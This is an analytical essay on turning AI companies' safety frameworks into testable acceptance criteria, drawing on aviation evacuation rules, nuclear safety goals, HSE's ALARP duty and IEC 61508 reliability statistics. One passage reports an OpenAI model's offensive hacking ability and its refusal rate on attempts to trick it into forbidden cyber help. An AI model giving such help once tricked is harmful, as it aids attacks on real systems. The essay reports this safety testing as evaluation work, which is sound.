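# Turning qualitative AI safety commitments into testable acceptance criteria

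## What makes a safety commitment testable

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish safety policies, usually called frameworks, in which they promise stronger protections or no release once a model becomes dangerous. These promises often describe the danger in general terms. In older industries such as aviation, regulators can usually judge a machine against an acceptance criterion, a statement made in advance of what result counts as safe enough. The closer an AI company's promise is to an acceptance criterion, the more fully an outsider can check it.

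Two provisions in force in 2026 show the contrast. For aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to show that a full load of passengers and crew can get "from the airplane to the ground under simulated emergency conditions within 90 seconds". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls for heightened protections once AI systems can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

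An inspector can test the aviation rule by filling an aircraft and checking whether anyone is still aboard after 90 seconds. A second inspector watching the same trial will record the same result. To test Anthropic's sentence, an inspector must first decide what "significantly" means. If a biology student's chance of making a weapon rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500, it has doubled, but she will still almost certainly fail. The inspector must also choose the students, find harmless tasks that can stand in for weapon-making, and decide what tools the students without the model may use. The policy helps with the choice of students by giving an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Because the other choices are left open, two competent inspectors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

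Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or on the protections that will then be necessary for safety. It asks for strong arguments instead, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### The six parts of an acceptance criterion

A complete acceptance criterion has six parts: the quantity measured, the limit, the conditions, the procedure and sample, the confidence required, and the decision that follows, including who makes it. A number alone does not make a requirement testable. The evacuation rule's limit of ninety seconds, for example, means little until somebody specifies how many people are on board and whether they can see the exits. The rule supplies most of the six parts. PilotFriend's *Appendix J to Part 25* reproduces its test conditions,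 and CustomsMobile's *Emergency evacuation*, a 2026 copy of the rule, includes the provision on who may accept other evidence.

| Part | What it settles | The evacuation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the tester measures | Time until everyone on board has reached the ground |
| Limit | Where a pass becomes a fail | 90 seconds |
| Conditions | The circumstances of the test | Darkness, real or simulated; aircraft in its normal attitude, landing gear extended |
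| Procedure and sample | What the tester does, with whom, how often | A live demonstration with the maximum number of passengers and the required crew |
| Confidence | How sure the tester must be that the result was not luck | No level stated |
| Decision and decider | What follows, and who rules on it | The manufacturer cannot certify that seating capacity without a pass; the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may accept equivalent evidence |

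How demanding the limit is depends largely on the test conditions. An aircraft that would trap people at night could meet the limit in daylight with half the seats empty. The appendix even covers the lamps outside, which may light the ground but must be low and shielded so that they do not shine in through the doors and windows. Regulators chose the limit and have changed it over time. When evacuation demonstrations first became compulsory, in March 1965, airlines had two minutes and used half the exits, according to the FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.803-1A*.

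This criterion is weakest on statistical confidence. An aircraft that would meet the time limit in only half of all attempts has an even chance of passing a single trial, and the rule doesn't set a number of repetitions that would expose the problem. The rule also requires judgement. The head of the FAA may accept a combination of analysis and testing in place of the full demonstration if it yields equivalent data, and someone has to decide what counts as equivalent. But the procedure specifies where that judgement is made and which official is accountable for it.

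Anthropic's threshold is strongest on the last of the six parts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The policy also identifies a quantity, the help a model gives to people with little training, but it does not specify how much help would meet the threshold or what trial would measure it.

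### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, with abilities ranging from writing software to answering questions about biology. This generality makes its risks hard to specify. An AI developer has to test a newly trained model to find out what it can do, whereas an aircraft manufacturer already knows how many seats it has installed.

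A framework is the developer's published policy for managing the severe risks that such models might pose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and METR counted twelve by December 2025.

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections or stop. The recurring threats are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google sets its thresholds by tracing the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each. Since April 2026,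 Google has also had lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and alert thresholds just below the main ones to give warning that a model may soon cross them.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model of given ability. For the weapons threshold quoted above, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and rewards for outsiders who find a way around the protections. It also lists security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model without the classifiers.

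Together, these make a conditional promise: if the model can do X, we will have Y in place, and if we cannot put Y in place, we will stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the first version of Anthropic's policy in these terms. The policy matched levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Not every framework includes a commitment to stop. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve, and for halting development in eight.

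Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument has some merit, but the change makes the commitment harder to test, because an inspector would also need to know what competitors are doing.

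OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows the conditional promise in use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By then, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, both because of this evidence and because AI agents on a hacking test had broken into another company's systems.

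On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. OpenAI also had experts work with Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and chained them into a full takeover of the browser. These results are substantial evidence that the commitment's "if" condition was met.

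The "then" half is harder to check. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release Astra with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement includes no minimum refusal rate for release, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguard passed.

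Conditional promises of this kind spread through the industry after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that build on the frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk tiers that are "measurable".

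### Testability, relevance and enforcement

A commitment can be easy to check and still have little to do with risk. One example is a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can measure compute easily, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls it an imperfect proxy because better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The forum would use compute at most as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

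The evacuation rule has a milder form of the same weakness. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* asks how many aircraft would have met the limit if the trials had resembled real evacuations. It points to airlines whose crew procedures assume that one exit in each pair will always work, although both may be blocked in an accident. The trial can be timed exactly, but the regulator still has to ask whether it tests the right thing.

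Other commitments are defined directly by harm that nobody can measure. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is very close to what the public would want to know, but estimating it requires predicting attacks that have not happened and judging which of them would have happened without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same trade-off across the field. Direct limits on risk, like those aviation regulators set per flight hour, have the closest link to harm, but AI lacks the accident history and well-understood failure modes that make such limits workable. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

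Vague wording is one reason commitments are untestable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the frameworks of twelve developers a median score of 18%, partly because vague promises made it hard to determine whether a company had kept them. A company could score 54% by adopting every leading practice its peers already use. Secrecy is another reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often rely on internal tests, so a third party cannot verify whether a threshold has been crossed, even when the threshold is fairly clear.

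A numerical threshold does not always make a commitment testable. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the company may "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before gave the company's view that its newest released model had not met it. As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But an outsider who doubts the forecast cannot check it by repeating a measurement.

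Finally, a company may face no consequences even when everyone can see that it has broken a commitment. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks before a summit in France, which the UK government expected in early 2025. Checking this requires only a list of published frameworks, and METR's list of December 2025 has none from six of the sixteen original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Seoul text describes its commitments as voluntary, names nobody to rule on a missed deadline and sets no consequence for missing one, so it lacks the sixth part of the criterion.

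## How engineers decide what level of risk is tolerable

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to define which risks would be intolerable. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants have had to do this for decades. They often combine a risk limit, the highest probability of a stated harm that they will accept, with a duty to keep reducing risk below the limit until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. British courts and regulators have settled who must prove what under this duty, and most of how to compare an improvement's cost with its benefit, even though the duty sounds as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

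### Limits on the chance of death

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its risk limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The method began with nuclear power. HSE published a comparison of nuclear and other industrial risks in 1988, in response to a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 2001 it extended the approach to workplace hazards in general.

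HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. People treat risks in the broadly acceptable region as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for more to be done about them. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with these risks in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

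For risks of death, HSE puts numbers on the boundaries:

| Who or what is at risk | Boundary | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public | Unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone | Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million |
| 50 or more people, killed in one accident at a major industrial site | Intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

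HSE justifies the lowest boundary by comparing it with risks people already live with. A person's chance of dying in a given year, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million barely changes it. Electricity kills about one in a million people a year, and few would give it up. HSE based the upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and it concedes that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, accidents at work killed about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates were far below the limit for workers, so in practice the duty to reduce tolerable risks matters more than the limit.

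The 50-death criterion addresses the risk of many people dying in a single accident, which limits on individual risk miss. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year. The plant might kill one of them every ten years, or 1,000 of them in a single disaster every 10,000 years. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but the public would react very differently. Engineers show the difference on an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. HSE took its criterion from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. The criterion therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

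A limit on individual risk also has to specify the individual. HSE uses hypothetical people with a fixed relationship to the hazard. To assess the direct radiation from a nuclear plant in normal operation, for example, an analyst might imagine a child who never leaves the nearest house. Using hypothetical people prevents an employer from meeting the limit by replacing workers every few months so that no real person is exposed for long.

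The limit depends partly on the cost of reducing the risk. HSE usually advises against building houses near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. This is ten times stricter than the upper limit for the public, because refusing permission for new houses costs much less than altering a site where people already live. HSE also doesn't treat its numbers as rigid. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable line, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

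### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from the accident record. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance for aircraft manufacturers, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of the total, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains. If new aircraft were to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and to divide the allowance equally among them:

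1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The accident rate came from historical data, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is an assumed round number. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended accident rate.

US aviation regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe failures have looser limits. One that could seriously injure or kill a few people may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that significantly increases the crew's workload no more than about once in 100,000.

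Test flights could not confirm the strictest limit, because a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability by combining the failure rates of parts they can test. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, a loss should happen about once in 10 billion hours.

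Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire could destroy both parts, or a mechanic could make the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes. Engineers check what is installed close together, what an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could damage, and whether one error in design or maintenance could affect every copy of a part.

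The FAA treats calculated failure probabilities as evidence in a wider judgement. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data. The FAA has kept the same probability values since the Concorde programme, but it does not regard them as targets for the accident rate.

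### Nuclear safety goals and their stand-in

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals by comparing reactors with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The prompt-death goal covers people within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*).

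If other accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. To check a plant against that number, an analyst would have to predict whether the fuel melts, whether the containment building holds, which way the wind blows and how quickly nearby residents evacuate. Instead, regulators commonly use core-damage frequency, the yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. The usual American benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor. A second benchmark of 1 in 100,000 applies to a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

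Simple arithmetic connects the benchmarks to the goal. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, and a person living nearby has a 1 in 20 chance of dying from it, that person's yearly risk is 1 in 2 million. Core-damage frequency is thus a stand-in for the harm regulators want to limit, and it is useful only while the assumptions linking it to deaths hold.

The NRC issued the goals as a policy statement, not a regulation, so their official status is weaker than their precision suggests. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998), although the policy statement does not contain that instruction. NRC (1998) also points out that because the goals are yearly averages, a plant can meet them despite short periods of much higher risk, such as maintenance work with the reactor's coolant partly drained.

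### As low as reasonably practicable

A British employer who is within HSE's limits still has to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* describes the leading case, in which a section of roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued, and the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

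In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. This test favours safety in two ways. A measure can be compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the reduction in risk. The owner must also prove the disproportion, and so loses if nobody has done the comparison.

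Most employers never weigh costs against risks themselves, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from good practice. It expects them at least to match the precautions in regulations, official guidance and recognised industry standards, whatever their own risk estimates show. A machine with dangerous moving parts needs its guard even if somebody uses it for only a minute. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the standard already struck the right balance between cost and risk. This makes compliance easy to inspect, but it depends on experience with the hazard. For a new hazard, or an old one in unusual circumstances, there may be no good practice to follow, and the employer then has to compare costs and risks from first principles.

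Suppose a chemical plant could install a device that cuts the yearly chance of an accident killing ten workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that the device lasts 25 years. If all ten are always present, each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year without it. That is a tenth of the limit for workers, so the risk is tolerable and the operator's duty depends on ALARP. The device would prevent:

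(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 deaths × 25 years = 0.0225 expected deaths

To compare this with the price of the device, HSE uses the value of preventing a fatality. This value describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk, though its name misleads people into thinking that it prices a life. If an average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, 100,000 such people would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used £1 million in 2001, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. A contributor to the thread *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, on a safety practitioners' forum, puts the later official value at just over £2 million.

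At £2 million per death prevented, preventing 0.0225 deaths is worth £45,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator could refuse to pay more than that. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must spend up to £450,000. A device that costs £200,000 is therefore optional under one reading of the duty and compulsory under the other, even though both use the same estimate of the risk. Discounting changes these limits much less. At HSE's 2001 rates, which reduce future benefits by 6% a year but raise them by 4% for expected income growth, the limits fall to about £35,000 and £355,000.

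HSE has rules to stop employers from overstating the cost of a safety measure. Employers can count only costs they cannot avoid, so they cannot include the price of a luxury version if a standard one would do. They must also subtract savings, such as reduced damage to property. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also ignores whether an operator can afford a measure, and holds large and small companies to the same standard.

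The size of the disproportion factor is the least settled part of the calculation. HSE requires a bias towards safety, but the extent of that bias has to be argued from the circumstances of each case. The forum contributor treats a measure as unlikely to be reasonably practicable once the factor exceeds 10. He also raises the main objection to large factors, that £20 million spent preventing one death might improve people's health much more if spent elsewhere.

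Lawyers disagree about whether the bias should exist. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that now governs workplace safety. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test.

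The phrase "grossly disproportionate" has been in use for more than 75 years without an agreed numerical value. The government has promised to define it in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. It also asked an expert panel to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry applies HSE's three regions. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the government's clarification of its risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September.

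In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a simpler solution, which is to rely on legal limits for radiation doses. For 50 years it has also required nuclear companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below those limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist who thinks the change is overdue because people disagree about what is reasonable and because the duty led to ever stricter precautions. Dropping the duty would make compliance easier to check, but it would also remove the main pressure on companies to do better than the limit. HSE's figures for farming and construction suggest how much risk a limit alone can allow.

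### When the numbers are wrong

All of these methods need an estimate of the risk, and for rare accidents the estimate comes from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the ways equipment and people could fail, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities. Small changes to the inputs can greatly change the result. Around 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which had the same design and owner. In the owner's first analysis, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but the ratio fell to two after recalculation.

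The corrected figure may well have been more accurate. But if a recalculation can change the result more than sixfold, a plant with an estimated core-damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 might really be at 1 in 8,000, which is too high to meet the benchmark. The group also found that the backup shutdown system in one family of reactors had been much less reliable in use than estimated in the risk assessments.

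When estimates are this uncertain, an organisation can arrive at the one it prefers. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' estimate would have met almost any limit, so a regulator has to examine the assumptions as well as the result. The FAA's 2024 guidance puts extra emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them, as Congress had asked in a 2020 law passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

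The most serious weakness is that analysts can count only the accidents they think of. The first large American study of reactor risk, published in 1975, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had three major core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi), or about one per 4,800 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents in that time would have been about 4%.

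Nuclear engineers can fairly object to the comparison because the study examined two American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed. With Chernobyl left out, the chance of at least two accidents rises to as much as 16%, which is too high to prove the estimate wrong. How the accidents happened is more informative than how many there were. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators that were supposed to cover for each other. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a tiny probability of losing them together, because that calculation assumes the generators fail independently.

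The accident at Three Mile Island partly supports the method. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as leading causes of core damage, and both contributed to the accident four years later. Many engineers conclude that risk assessment is better at finding a plant's weak points than at producing a single trustworthy number. They also rely on rules that do not depend on the number, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. When HSE cannot estimate how likely an accident is, it assumes the accident will happen and concentrates on limiting the consequences.

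The FAA also points to results, judging that aircraft systems governed by both calculation and design rules have been acceptably safe in service. This argument is strong in aviation because airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators would soon notice if systems failed 100 times as often as manufacturers had calculated. The world's nuclear plants add only about 400 reactor-years of experience annually. If every reactor were exactly at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, a core-damage accident would occur about every 25 years on average, and regulators could wait decades to learn that the true rate was twice as high.

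## How engineers turn a risk limit into requirements for each part of a system

A risk limit covers a whole plant or aircraft, but the engineer who chooses a valve or writes a control program needs a requirement for that part alone. Many industries derive one with IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and computer-based safety equipment. Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of acceptable failure rates. The method works well for devices whose failures engineers can count but less well for software, and most of the conditions it depends on do not hold for an AI model.

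### The four bands

A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a specific dangerous event threatens. For example, a shutdown system stops a pump when the pressure in a tank rises too high. A plant may need this shutdown only once in ten years, so engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when needed. A system that steers a machine all day has no separate demands, so engineers limit its number of dangerous failures per hour instead. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the line between these two measures at one demand a year.

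| Level | Chance of failing when needed (up to one demand a year) | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

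The two columns describe roughly the same level of danger. A year has about 10,000 hours (8,760). If the plant needs a function once a year and the function fails 1 time in 100, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour is at the strict end of SIL 4.

### Dividing a limit among layers of protection

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm tells the operator to act, but this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve should then release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. With only these two protections, the tank would burst at a yearly rate of:

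0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

If the risk limit is 5 in a million a year, this is 20 times too high, and the plant needs another safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. To find out how reliable the shutdown must be, engineers divide the accident rate they can tolerate by the rate at which they will need the shutdown, a formula that the equipment maker Omron gives in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

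5/1,000,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = 0.05

The shutdown may therefore fail at most 5% of the time, which puts it in SIL 1. It must divide the frequency of harm by a number (its risk reduction factor) of at least 20.

Each SIL covers a range of failure rates, so the buyer should specify the 5% as well as the level. A shutdown that fails 9% of the time also meets SIL 1, but the tank would burst at almost twice the permitted rate. The required level also depends on the other layers. Without the relief valve, the plant would need the shutdown 100 times as often, so the shutdown would have to meet SIL 3 and fail at most once in 2,000 demands.

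As with aircraft parts, the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown both relied on one pressure sensor that failed 1 time in 100, sensor failures alone would let the tank burst at twice the permitted rate.

### How much testing can prove

An engineer could check the 5% requirement by triggering the shutdown many times. If the shutdown fails with probability p, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still plausible after n straight successes is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 trials without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the shutdown fails no more than 5% of the time.

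Stricter requirements need proportionally more trials. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. By the same rule, aviation's strictest limit requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but rarely by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for a single failure would be about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought that few projects could afford more than ten copies.

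Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior belief can make up for less testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must start the test already more or less believing that the program can run that long.

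Littlewood and Strigini argued that it is reasonable to limit the chance of a failure to one in a billion, even though no test can confirm that a system meets that limit. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, the limit still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and it covers only one of many critical systems on board.

Rarely used software is an exception. In Butler and Finelli's 1993 calculation, a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to reach its first expected failure. A program with the same reliability requirement that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Computers are now much faster and cheaper, so developers can simulate far more use. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers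 is correct.

### Why software is different

Combining the failure rates of parts works for hardware because parts wear out or break at different times. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault is in the program from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. An identical spare copy will fail on the same input, so it gives no protection against the fault.

Developers have tried to get around this by asking separate teams to write the same program and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs and that run once a second. The chance that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million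 inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Separate versions still improve reliability, but developers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to find how often the whole system will fail.

Overload tests do not help much with software. An engineer who puts twice the normal load on a beam learns something about how it will behave under the normal load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and it may fail on a particular combination of ordinary inputs.

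Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

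### Rules for how to write the program

Since nobody can measure such low failure rates in advance, safety standards regulate how developers write the software. In IEC 61508, hardware must meet a numerical failure target, while software needs a "systematic capability", a rating from 1 to 4 of how well its development guards against design faults. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the standard's next edition, grades the required techniques against this rating. It also adds requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change to check whether it broke anything.

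Aviation's DO-178 standard has a similar scheme of design assurance levels, from A to E. Level A applies to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E to software that has no effect on safety. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can check both requirements from the test records, but cannot tell from them how often the program will fail in flight.

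The committee behind DO-178 considered numerical limits for software errors but rejected them because the available methods did not yield "results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. In Littlewood and Strigini's unflattering paraphrase, the regulator requires a very low failure rate and, because nobody can prove that the software meets it, adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification".

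IEC 61508 allows more use of measurement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Such tests also take longest at SIL 4.

### Do the methods deliver the reliability?

The best evidence for careful development methods is the service record of products built with them. Bell's US telephone switches, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But a service record takes years to build up, and a regulator has to decide before the product enters service.

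A developer could point instead to earlier products made by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much this is worth. If all n previous products met their reliability target, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will also meet it is:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

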